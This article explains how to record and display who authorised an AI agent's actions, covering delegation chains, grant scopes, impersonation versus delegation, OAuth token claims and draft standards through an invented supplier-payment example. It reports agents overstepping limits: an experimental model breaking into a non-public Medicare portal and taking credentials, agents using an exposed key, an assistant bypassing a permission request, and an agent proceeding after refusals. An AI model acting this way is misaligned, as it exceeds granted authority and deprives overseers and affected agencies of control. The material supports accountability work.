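# Showing who authorised an AI agent's action

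## How an AI agent comes to act on someone's authority

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human supervision. People or organisations authorise agents, often through other agents, to send messages, change files and spend money. Anyone checking such an action has to find out who authorised it, within what limits and through which handovers, and what the result was. The subject draws on identity and access management, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what on a system, and on the design of displays that people can read correctly.

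Official work on agent authorization is recent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 responses, according to *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. In October 2026, NIST published ten design tenets, which it acknowledges current standards and technology do not yet fully meet.

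### From a request to an action

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent takes actions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online sign-in), uses the word "agent" for systems that take actions based on decisions the model makes while it runs. A conventional program follows rules that its programmers wrote beforehand, whereas an agent chooses its next step using what it has just found, so nobody can list all its steps in advance.

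The model only produces output such as text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that do things like send an email, query a database or make a payment. Many tools are wrappers around a service's existing programming interface, with a description of what the function does and what inputs it takes. In a tool call, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, and the software around the model runs the function and returns the result. Much of this communication uses two open standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other.

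Booth and colleagues describe the process as a loop. The system takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context, processes what it finds, may take some action, and returns a response. It can repeat these steps several times before it finishes. One sentence from a person can therefore set off many tool calls, none of which the person specifically asked for.

Instructions to agents are also vaguer than the inputs that older software receives. Clicking a "Pay" button clearly signals intent, and a system can log it as such. But a person may forward a long email thread to an agent with a short instruction, or upload a scanned invoice with a voice command. The agent then has to work out what the person wants and how much authority they meant to hand over. South sees this ambiguity as a main reason why agents need new authorisation models.

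In an invented example, Maria, a finance manager, lets an assistant agent pay her company's approved suppliers up to £5,000 per invoice until Friday. The assistant reads the incoming invoices and matches one to the supplier list. It hands the payment to a second agent, which specialises in payments, and sets that agent a limit of £2,000. The payment agent calls the bank's payment tool and pays £1,840. Maria did not choose the invoice or type the amount, and she may not know that the payment agent exists, but the payment still depends on the permission she gave.

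### Grants and the chain they form

Maria is the *principal*, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and gets its authority from. Every agent needs one. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu argue that no automated system creates its own authority and that it can exercise only what a principal granted. They allow that the principal may have received the right from someone else. Maria, for example, can spend the company's money because of her job. For most purposes the example can start with her, though an auditor might also want to check who gave Maria her authority.

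A *grant* is one act of giving authority, with a giver, a receiver, a scope and an end time. In the example, Maria makes one grant to the assistant, and the assistant makes another to the payment agent. A grant's *scope* is the set of actions, resources, amounts and conditions it covers. Maria's grant covers payments to approved suppliers of up to £5,000 per invoice, but it doesn't limit the total. Twenty invoices of £4,900 would each be within scope and would total £98,000, which someone who reads "limit: £5,000" on a screen could easily miss.

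Where a limit is enforced matters as much as its size. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The traveller could put credit card details in the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the budget would then hold only if the model followed that instruction, and hidden instructions in a web page might cause it not to. The paper favours having the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit. Maria's £5,000 limit could likewise be a sentence in the assistant's instructions or a rule that the payment system applies. A summary of her grant would look the same in either case, but only the rule would stop a £6,000 payment if the model ignored its instructions.

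Bucci and Lu draw on the same point when they distinguish capability, what a system is technically able to do, from authority, what it has the right to do. Where nothing enforces the difference, a system acts to the limits of its capability. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product developer describes how their team tested an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had attacked the assistant or told it to do so, within seconds it skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly.

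The *delegation chain* is the ordered list of grants that leads from the principal, through any agents in between, to the agent that acted. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common sign-in standard, defines the term similarly. Authority should narrow, or at least not widen, as it passes along the chain; security engineers call the narrowing attenuation. The agent at the end may do only what every grant in the chain allows. If S₁ is the scope of Maria's grant and S₂ is the scope of the assistant's, the payment agent's real authority is the overlap, S₁ ∩ S₂, and its ceiling is the smaller of £5,000 and £2,000.

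Anyone who reads only one grant in the chain can misjudge what the payment agent is allowed to do. An invoice for £2,300 is within Maria's grant, but the payment agent is not allowed to pay it. If the assistant had instead passed on a limit of £8,000, the second grant would look valid by itself, but a payment of £7,000 under it would be unauthorised. If the assistant's grant left out the words "approved suppliers", Maria's condition would still bind the payment agent, which might have no access to it.

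Cryptographic methods can stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the choice of scope may still depend on a model. A credential could thus guarantee that the assistant passed on no more than £5,000 of authority per invoice, while the figure of £2,000 was still the assistant's own guess at what was sensible. Other handovers lack even that guarantee. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an agent identity protocol, objects that when one agent passes a task to another, nothing in MCP or A2A verifies the first agent's authority, restricts the second agent's scope or records the handover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that MCP now supports scoped credentials for agents that act for a user. Those credentials cover the step from a user's agent to a tool,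 whereas *AIP*'s objection concerns the step from one agent to another, which is the step Maria's assistant took.

The *action history*, also called a trace, is the time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls and results. It shows what the agent did, whereas a delegation chain shows what the agent was allowed to do. For a call from one agent to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task description, the authorisation used, the time and the outcome. Maria's history would run from the assistant's reading of the invoice, through its message to the payment agent, to the bank's confirmation of the £1,840 payment.

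A checker needs both records. The history shows that £1,840 left the account, but the checker needs the grants to tell whether anyone had allowed it. A grant permitting payments up to £2,000 doesn't show whether any were made. Joined, the two records form the *chain of custody*, which lets a checker trace an action back to its authority and a grant forward to its effects.

The phrase "chain of custody" comes from the handling of physical evidence. When police recover a knife, someone records what it is, where and when it was found, and who picked it up. Everyone who handles it afterwards adds an entry, until a lawyer produces it in court. The record is meant to show that the knife in court is the one from the scene. Archivists use the same idea for manuscripts, and food companies use it for meat.

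The comparison with agents is useful but inexact. A knife is in one place at a time, but Maria keeps her authority after granting some of it and could grant the same authority to three agents at once, so the record branches. A knife should also arrive unchanged, while authority should usually become narrower as it is passed on. If the payment agent had ended up with permission to do everything Maria may do, something would have gone wrong.

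### A borrowed login and an agent's own identity

All of this assumes that the records can distinguish an agent from the person it works for, but often they cannot. The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it the user's own login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by NIST staff, describes this as a common pattern but gives no figure. Running an agent on a laptop under the laptop owner's account has much the same effect.

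*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an internet standard for swapping one access credential for another. It predates current AI agents and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, A receives B's rights within some context, and whoever receives A's request there cannot tell A from B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and explicitly acts for B, so the credential can name both.

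In Maria's case the bank's log would differ like this:

| Entry in the log | Agent uses Maria's login | Agent uses its own identity, on Maria's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the payment | Maria | The payment agent |
| For whom | No entry | Maria |
| Who passed the task on | No entry | The assistant, if the credential has room for it |
| Amount | £1,840 | £1,840 |

The left-hand log records the wrong actor, and nothing in it reveals the error. If the payment turns out to be a mistake, Maria cannot show that she did not make it herself. She could also make a payment by hand and later blame the assistant. NIST stresses the damage to non-repudiation, the property of a record that keeps people from credibly denying what they did. Banking and health care rely on this property.

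Jones and colleagues note that a credential that lets an agent impersonate someone can be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. An engineer could give the payment agent a credential in Maria's name that is valid for one payment of up to £2,000. This would limit what the agent could do, but the log would still show Maria as the actor instead of the agent. Giving the agent Maria's password is worse, because it creates the same problem in the log and also gives the agent access to everything she can reach.

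When an agent acts through a shared administrator account, the log doesn't show who asked it to act. In the Biometric Update article about the over-eager assistant, an invented employee named Emily asks for access to a dashboard, and an agent with a powerful shared account grants it. The log records the service account but not Emily's request, so nobody can later establish who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

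Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives a workable rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, runs under its own identity. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries that person's identity too. The agent can do only what both are permitted to do, and the logs show both names. Under this rule, the payment to Maria's supplier should carry her name as well as the agent's.

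South and colleagues say that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the action. A log entry naming the user and the agent meets only part of this requirement. When several agents are involved, the last service in the chain also has to be able to trace the path back to the original user, which South regards as much harder once the chain crosses from one organisation to another. Verification is also difficult when an agent operates a web browser by clicking and typing, because it uses the same pages as the user and the website can hardly tell the two apart.

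A genuine credential also does not prove that the agent did what its principal wanted. *AI Identity* (2026) makes this point and adds that hundreds of copies of one agent can run at once under the same identity. If Maria's company ran fifty copies of the payment agent, the log would need to record which copy paid the £1,840, not just the agent's name.

### Who checks, and two reasons to show them less

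A *checker* is anyone who inspects an agent's action. Checkers include the user, here Maria, who wants to know whether the assistant did what she asked. An approver allows or refuses a proposed action, as Maria's director might for an invoice above her limit. An affected outsider, such as the supplier, has no control over the agent. An auditor tests whether a whole set of payments followed the company's rules. An investigator works backwards from one payment that went wrong.

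None of them wants to see the full chain of custody at once, and some of them should never see all of it. These two problems need different remedies. A brief *default view*, meaning what a checker sees before opening anything, gives checkers less to read without restricting what they can open. Maria might see only "£1,840 paid to an approved supplier, within your limit", and could click to see the invoice, the two grants and the tool calls.

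*Minimal disclosure* means giving each checker only the information the check requires, with no way to access the rest. The supplier may need proof that the payment was authorised, but it doesn't need to know that Maria's assistant can pay up to £5,000 per invoice, which might well influence how much it charges next time. According to South, the traceability that makes an audit possible also lets others track people across services and profile their behaviour. Cryptographic techniques can ease this conflict by letting an agent prove one claim, for example that it may access medical data, without revealing its underlying identity. South adds that these techniques remain difficult to fit into existing identity standards and regulatory requirements.

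Shortening what a page displays is easy to confuse with restricting who can see the information, because the two can look identical on a screen. If the supplier's payment page puts Maria's limit behind a "details" button, the page is shorter, but anyone who clicks the button can still see the limit. The opposite mistake is to give an auditor only the one-line summary that suits Maria, which protects nobody and leaves the auditor unable to check the payment.

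## Deciding what a checker needs to know

Whatever form a display takes, a checker should be able to answer six questions from it about a single action:

- Who asked for it?
- Which agent acted?
- What did that agent's authority cover at that moment?
- Who or what approved this particular action?
- What did the agent do?
- Can anyone undo it, or withdraw the authority behind it?

Maria asked for the payment by telling the assistant to pay approved suppliers. The payment agent then paid the supplier £1,840. It had authority to pay approved suppliers up to £2,000 per invoice until Friday, and because the amount was under that limit, the payment went through without a person approving it. The bank may be able to recall the money. Maria can cancel her grant of authority, but that only prevents further payments.

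The words "at that moment" matter because permissions change. If an auditor looks on Monday, a screen of current permissions would show none, and a proper payment would look unauthorised. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If an agent pays £7,000 under a £5,000 limit and Maria later raises the limit to £10,000, the earlier payment would look fine under the current setting. An October 2026 column in Infosecurity Magazine therefore recommends keeping evidence of the permissions in force at the time of the action. It also recommends that a policy layer, rather than the model's own reasoning, make and record each decision to allow an action.

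Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from whether the authority for it can be withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations to make sure they can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what agents do, but some actions cannot be reversed. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out that restoring a file does not retract a release that has already gone out, and that a mistaken non-refundable ticket may call for compensation. Their list of questions also covers whether anyone independent checked the result and how an affected person can challenge it.

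### A legitimate assignment and an unauthorised step

If a checker knows who asked for a task, everything done under it can look authorised. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task, according to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. The model had trouble finding them, and it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

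OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the Australian prime minister as saying that the agent met blocks, found a way around them and "didn't accept no for an answer".

The assignment was harmless and covered reading public statistics. A display headed "Research on medicine spending, assigned by OpenAI" would have been accurate, but it would have misled anyone who took it to cover the intrusion. OpenAI could not have authorised the intrusion, because a principal can grant only authority it has, and the files belonged to an Australian government agency. A checker therefore has to ask about authority for each step and each system the agent touched.

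OpenAI's review also identified a case that is harder to judge, in which its agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system belonging to Victoria's health information agency. The company says it is unclear how much of the system's information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's access policies. The key worked, but that does not settle whether the agents had any right to make the query.

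### Five facts behind the word "authorised"

A single "authorised" mark beside an action could stand for any of five facts:

- a system identified the person behind the request;
- a system permitted the action;
- someone approved the action;
- the principal intended it;
- the agent carried it out.

Each can hold while the next one fails.

An online shop may know which shopper has signed in but still refuse to let an agent use her account to buy things for her. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses who should have the final say. Platforms have real reasons to refuse, such as system load, weaker fraud detection and the exposure of other people's data, but a refusal can also protect their business model. Zhang and Xu favour certification, under which a platform could not turn away a certified agent just because it is automated. Without such a rule, the shopper and the shop can disagree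 about what the agent's authority covered.

A system can permit an action that nobody approved. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had students ask an agent to plan a two-day schedule. The agent had access to its working folder and saved the schedule there as a file without notifying them. Eight of the 20 students described the file as a surprise.

Someone can also approve an action that the principal did not intend. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview in which a software practitioner recalled approving an action and the agent then doing something different from what they expected. Maria's director might also approve a £6,000 invoice that the company had already paid, although Maria never wanted to pay it twice.

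Finally, the principal can intend an action that never takes effect. Maria wants the supplier paid and the payment agent reports success, but the bank is holding the transfer for a fraud check. Another interviewee in the same study steps in when an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes.

The later facts can be true even when the earlier ones are false. In the Medicare case, for example, the agent carried out actions that OpenAI had neither authorised nor intended. Five yes-or-no facts can combine in 32 ways, but a tick is either present or absent, so it can distinguish only two.

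They also rest on different evidence. A sign-in record is evidence of identity, the access rules of permission, an approval record of approval, and the bank's confirmation of whether the payment went through. No system records what Maria had in mind, so a mark reading "as intended" would be a guess. A display can instead put her instruction, in her own words, next to the action and let her compare them.

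### Errors or overstepped authority?

The study by Pochampally and colleagues is relevant to whether users care about these distinctions. The 20 participants were computer science undergraduates who knew chatbots well but had little experience of agents. Each used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule, and checking which file to submit for an assignment. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

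Students most wanted the agent to ask before acting in the email task, where the average score was 4.65, against 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was also lowest in the email task, at 3.10. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for users' regret that an agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even if it did the job well.

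Overstepped authority seems to be the main complaint in the students' comments, but the ratings don't rule out errors as a cause. The email task also had the lowest success score, 3.70, while the others scored between 4.30 and 4.80, so some of the unhappiness may have been about the email itself.

The word "authority" is also hard to apply here, because the task was to draft *and send* an email. One student conceded having told the agent to send it but still thought a person should review it first. Of the five facts, the agent had permission and a general instruction, but it lacked the approval of the finished message that the student wanted. A display reading "You asked for this email to go out" would have been true but would not have addressed the complaint.

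Students' wish for approval was lowest for the assignment check, even though the researchers had rated it as the task with the highest stakes. In that task, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to act on it, whereas the email went to someone else and could not be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students wanted approval more for the email because it was both irreversible and visible to outsiders. They acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the cause.

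### What practitioners can see, and what developers publish

Software practitioners are better placed than most checkers because they can read code and logs. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Practitioners mostly understood agents through what they could inspect afterwards. About 74% of survey respondents reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67% checked its reasoning trace or logs.

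While 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, 62.6% also doubted actions that agents claimed to be taking. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. The gap between the two groups may mean little because they answered in different formats, but people tend to overestimate how much they understand.

Interviewees described blind spots that match several of the six questions. One couldn't easily follow which files an agent had opened and wanted a map of "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". Another said that you can't really see what sub-agents are doing or what instructions they are using, and wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. In Maria's case, a checker who couldn't see sub-agents would miss the payment agent and, with it, the £2,000 limit.

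One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. An agent that continues after a refusal may have found an acceptable alternative, or it may have gone against the refusal. A checker cannot tell which happened from a record that shows only the refusal and the finished work.

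When asked what they wanted, 57.9% of respondents chose lasting activity records or audit logs, 56.1% chose finer control over permissions, and 45.8% chose a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. More detail won't help by itself, since 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or had too much to read. These figures are self-reports from volunteers, whom the researchers found partly through professional contacts and social media. They show what practitioners notice and find lacking, but don't measure how well anyone checks.

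Public descriptions of agents have a similar gap. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 documents and coded whether a reader could clearly find given functions in each. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Forty documents clearly described the tools through which the agent acted, and 37 clearly described traces or monitoring. Only 17 clearly described the limits of the agent's authority, while 38 did so partially and 8 were unclear. The closest measure of approval was whether a document placed a pause or review before a consequential action, which six did clearly and 40 partially. Two clearly described a way to repair an action's effects, and one clearly described a way for people to challenge the action.

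A document in the large "partial" group might state that an agent has limited permissions without explaining how a request in ordinary language maps onto those limits, or mention human review without saying when it happens. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and a single coder did the main coding, so the exact counts deserve some caution. Public documents also can't show controls that a company keeps private. Even so, the pattern appeared in both research papers and other documents. A designer who builds a display only from what agent software usually exposes can probably show plenty about what the agent did but much less about who allowed it.

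### Different checkers, different answers

The six questions stay the same for every checker, but the useful answers differ. In Maria's company they might look like this, with the approver considering an invoice above her limit:

| Question | User (Maria) | Approver (her director) | Affected outsider (the supplier) | Auditor | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Which of her instructions led to the payment | Maria, and her instruction | The company responsible | The principal behind each payment | Every grant, back to Maria |
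| Which agent acted? | The payment agent, and its link to her assistant | The agent that will pay | That an agent acted for the company | Each agent's identity and owner | The exact running copy and its credential |
| What did its authority cover? | Her limit, and any narrower one | The limit that this invoice exceeds | Confirmation that it covered this payment | The limits and rules in force at the time | The same, and where the software enforced them |
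| Who or what approved it? | Herself, a colleague or a rule | Any approvals so far | The company's confirmation | The approver or rule, with the time | Also what the approver saw |
| What did the agent do? | Amount, payee and result | The exact payment it proposes | The payment concerning the supplier | Comparable records for all payments | Every step, and what the agent read first |
| Can anyone undo it or withdraw authority? | How, and by when | Whether the money is recoverable | Whom to contact about a mistake | Whether past withdrawals took effect | What is still running and how to stop it |

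Maria needs to connect the payment with something she said and to know what she can still change. She doesn't need to see each tool call unless something looks wrong. Her director is the only one of the five who must decide before the money leaves, so the payment's exact effect and the chance of getting the money back matter more than how the assistant found the invoice. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an action is to repair, the stronger the case for evidence and independent review beforehand. They also warn against asking for approval of everything, because constant requests wear people down.

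The supplier has no login to Maria's system and never agreed to deal with an agent. For people in this position, Shi and DiFranzo suggest showing the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected. A reference number for the payment would let the supplier raise a dispute without seeing the company's internal records. But outsiders first need to know that an agent acted at all. In the Medicare case, the affected outsider was Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and it received notice on 10 September of access that had occurred on 18 June.

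An auditor needs the same fields for every payment in order to add up the twenty invoices of £4,900 that each fell within Maria's limit. The auditor also needs the version of the rules in force when each payment was made, because a payment that breaks today's policy may have complied with last month's.

An investigator can't know in advance which detail will explain a bad payment. If a forged invoice misled the assistant, the grants, the agent's identity and the amount might all look normal, and the cause would be in what the assistant read. The column in Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording which documents and messages an agent read, when it retrieved them and whether they influenced a decision. It also suggests that organisations test their records by picking one consequential action an agent performed last week and trying to explain it using only existing records.

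## Recording each grant and handover

To show a checker who authorised Maria's payment, a system has to record five events as they happen: Maria giving the assistant authority, the assistant passing some of it on, software checking the proposed payment, the payment going out, and any later withdrawal of the authority.

### From the first grant to a withdrawal

Maria types a sentence, but the payment system needs exact terms. "Until Friday" could mean the start or the end of the day, and "approved suppliers" refers to a list that a colleague may edit. Software therefore turns her sentence into a structured grant with an exact end time, shows it to her, and stores it when she agrees. The record should also keep her original words, because the structured grant is an interpretation of them. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example record that also stores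 the text the user saw, how and when they confirmed it, and which version of the screen they used.

The assistant's grant to the payment agent is a separate entry that lists Maria's grant as its parent. Before adding it, the server that issues credentials should confirm that the assistant's authority is still valid, that the assistant may pass it on, and that the new scope fits inside the old one. Liu and colleagues also recommend asking the user first when the receiving agent is new to them, the operation is risky (such as a financial transaction), or the handover is to another organisation. Under these recommendations, the assistant should have asked Maria before bringing in the payment agent, unless she had already agreed to handovers of that sort.

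Just before the money moves, the payment system compares the proposed payment with the grants and records its decision. It should record refusals as well as approvals. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) requires this because an unusual run of refused calls can be an early sign that someone is manipulating an agent.

The entry for the payment should cite the grant that allowed it. The system that made the payment should write the entry, since an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. If someone withdraws the grant, a new entry records the time of the withdrawal, and the original grant stays in the record.

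A compact record of the £1,840 payment could look like this, with all times in UTC:

```
I1  Mon 30 Nov 2026, 09:00   INSTRUCTION   Maria
    "Pay our approved suppliers, up to £5,000 an invoice, until Friday."

G1  Mon 30 Nov, 09:02        GRANT         Maria -> assistant
    Scope: pay approved suppliers, up to £5,000 per invoice
    Ends: Fri 4 Dec, 23:59                 Based on: I1

G2  Wed 2 Dec, 11:14         GRANT         assistant -> payment agent, copy 7
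    Scope: pay approved suppliers, up to £2,000 per invoice
    Ends: Fri 4 Dec, 23:59                 Parent: G1

C1  Wed 2 Dec, 11:15         CHECK         payment system
    £1,840; payee on supplier list, version 31; G1 and G2 in force
    Allowed by rule, no individual approval

A1  Wed 2 Dec, 11:15         PAYMENT       payment agent, copy 7
    £1,840 for invoice 2207                Under: G2, C1

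R1  Wed 2 Dec, 11:16         RESULT        bank
    Transfer completed                     For: A1
```

### The same record in shared vocabularies

Maria's company and its bank may use different names for the same things, which makes their records hard to join. PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, offers general terms to describe how something came about. An *entity* is a thing, such as an invoice. An *activity*, such as a payment, happens over a period of time. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, so in PROV the word covers Maria and her company as well as the software. The relation *actedOnBehalfOf* connects two agents. It can record that the payment agent acted on behalf of the assistant, and that the assistant acted on behalf of Maria.

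*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes record types specifically for AI agents. Users, agents and outside services each write records of their own behaviour, and a store separate from the agent keeps them. Each record includes a trace identifier shared by the whole task and a reference to an earlier event.

| Entry | In PROV terms | In the auditing architecture |
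|---|---|---|
| I1, Maria's instruction | Entity, attributed to Maria | Interaction Record |
| G1, Maria's grant | Entity; the assistant actedOnBehalfOf Maria | Delegation Record, plus an Authorization Transition Record for the new permission |
| G2, the assistant's grant | Entity; the payment agent actedOnBehalfOf the assistant | Delegation Record |
| C1, the check | Activity that used G1 and G2 | No type of its own; the Action Record includes the scope and expiry |
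| A1, the payment | Activity, associated with the payment agent | Action Record |
| R1, the bank's result | Entity that the payment generated | The bank's own record of the outcome |

In PROV, *actedOnBehalfOf* has no place for a limit or an end time, and it doesn't imply permission. Even if the payment agent paid £50,000, it could still have acted on Maria's behalf in PROV's sense. The grants therefore need separate entries that include their limits. The auditing architecture's Delegation Record has fields for scope and constraints. It is less clear where a refused payment would go, since an Action Record describes something that took effect.

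### What the "act" claim identifies and omits

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, also known as RFC 8693, already offers a way to name the agents in a chain. A *token* is a digital credential that software presents with a request, and a *claim* is one named piece of information inside it. An authorisation server issues the tokens and usually signs them. After the handover, the payment agent's token might contain these claims:

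```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "supplier-payments",
  "exp": 1796428799,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the token represents. The outer "act" (actor) names the agent now using the token, and the "act" nested inside it names the previous agent. With more handovers, the earliest agent would be the most deeply nested. The scope and the expiry time, here the last second of Friday, apply to the whole token.

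An "act" claim holds only information about identity. Jones and colleagues exclude expiry times from it because they would be meaningless there. The token therefore shows that the assistant came before the payment agent, but not when the assistant handed over the task or what limit it set. Neither £5,000 nor £2,000 appears in the token. A related claim, "may_act", can name in advance who is eligible to act for Maria, but it too holds only information about identity.

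Earlier agents in the nested claim are also listed only for information. Under the standard, services are to base access decisions on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. A bank that had stopped trusting the assistant couldn't refuse the payment just because the assistant is listed as an earlier agent.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard also has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications don't classify types of actor consistently. A checker who sees "assistant" may not be able to tell whether that means a person, an AI agent or an ordinary program.

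### Three proposals for a fuller record

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the "act" claim and adding a second, "delegation_chain", which lists the handovers from newest to oldest. Each entry must name the giver, the receiver and the time. It can also include the scope, a machine-readable policy, a short description and a reference to the user's original consent. The £2,000 limit would fit in the policy.

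The token that the user first gives an agent has no chain, so Maria's chain would begin with the assistant's handover to the payment agent. Her grant would appear only through her user identifier and, optionally, the reference to her consent. A minimal entry can also leave out the scope and the policy. The bank could then confirm that the assistant handed over to the payment agent, but it would have to trust the server that the £2,000 limit was within the one Maria set.

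*Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) focuses on how a request changes as it passes from agent to agent. Dalugoda compares this to an intern who goes out for a coffee and returns with a pound of beans. The result can be wrong even when every agent stays within its authority and so no system refuses anything. HDP therefore records the person's request and then how each agent interpreted the task.

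HDP's purpose narrowed during 2026. In March, *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) described seven checks, including one for expiry, that an agent could run before acting. The October draft removes that use and forbids services from allowing or refusing anything because of an HDP record. Dalugoda argues that a second check beside a system's normal access control gives attackers another target and can cause refusals that the main system can't handle. If the payment agent acted on Saturday, HDP would record the step, and an auditor would have to report afterwards that the agent had acted too late.

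Nelson's delegation receipt is meant to block actions. It contains allowed and forbidden actions, a time window, and a *hash* of the instructions given to the agent by its operator, the company that builds and deploys it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text changes. Maria would sign the receipt, and the assistant could not start until a public log had recorded it. If the operator rewrote the assistant's instructions on Tuesday, the hashes would no longer match and the next check would fail. Nelson assigns these checks to the agent itself, so a bank that wanted protection from a faulty agent would have to run them too.

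| | "act" claim | "delegation_chain" | HDP | Delegation receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at each handover | None | Optional | At most in a free-text summary | Allowed actions and time window |
| Who signs | Usually the server, over the whole token | The server signs every entry; the delegating agent should too | The issuer, which creates the record for the person, signs every entry | The user signs the first receipt; an agent links later ones to it |
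| What a verifier can check | The current agent, and the token's scope and expiry | Also the order of handovers and, where recorded, their limits | Whether anyone altered the recorded entries | Scope, time, withdrawal and changes to instructions |
| Can a failed check block the action? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If only the server signs a "delegation_chain" entry, an attacker who controls the server can invent a handover. Adding the agent's signature prevents that. In HDP's current version, the issuer's key signs the agents' entries as well. Dalugoda acknowledged in March that such a signature shows that the issuer recorded a step, not that the named agent took it.

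Nelson's draft has an unresolved mismatch between signing and verification keys. The assistant is supposed to use its own key to sign the link between its receipt and Maria's, but the verifier is supposed to check that signature with the public key in the parent receipt, which is Maria's.

Long chains also take up space. Liu and colleagues estimate 500 to 1,000 bytes per entry, so five handovers could add 5 kilobytes to a token. By default, many systems accept only about 8 kilobytes of such data with a request. A server can instead store the chain and put a reference in the token. Liu and colleagues recommend a maximum of five handovers, and Nelson recommends three.

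Of the four formats, only the "act" claim belongs to an agreed standard, RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet standards body, published as a Proposed Standard in January 2020. The rest are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months unless someone replaces them. As of 5 December 2026, the "delegation_chain" draft, which Liu and colleagues posted in June, is due to expire on 8 December. Nelson posted the receipts draft as an independent submission, and it expires on 15 December. The HDP draft, an individual proposal, runs until 9 April 2027. When Dalugoda revised it in October, its reference software still contained the checks that the revision removes. The first version of the auditing architecture expired on 19 November.

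NIST is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments on the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues. In mid-November, NCCoE's web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as "potential" and invited feedback on its scope. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper has "AI".) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, mentions a planned project to demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents.

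### No wider and no longer than the parent grant

A grant made under another has to stay within its scope and may not outlast it. If grant *i* has scope Sᵢ, start time bᵢ and end time eᵢ, the next grant must satisfy

Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ, bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ and eᵢ₊₁ ≤ eᵢ.

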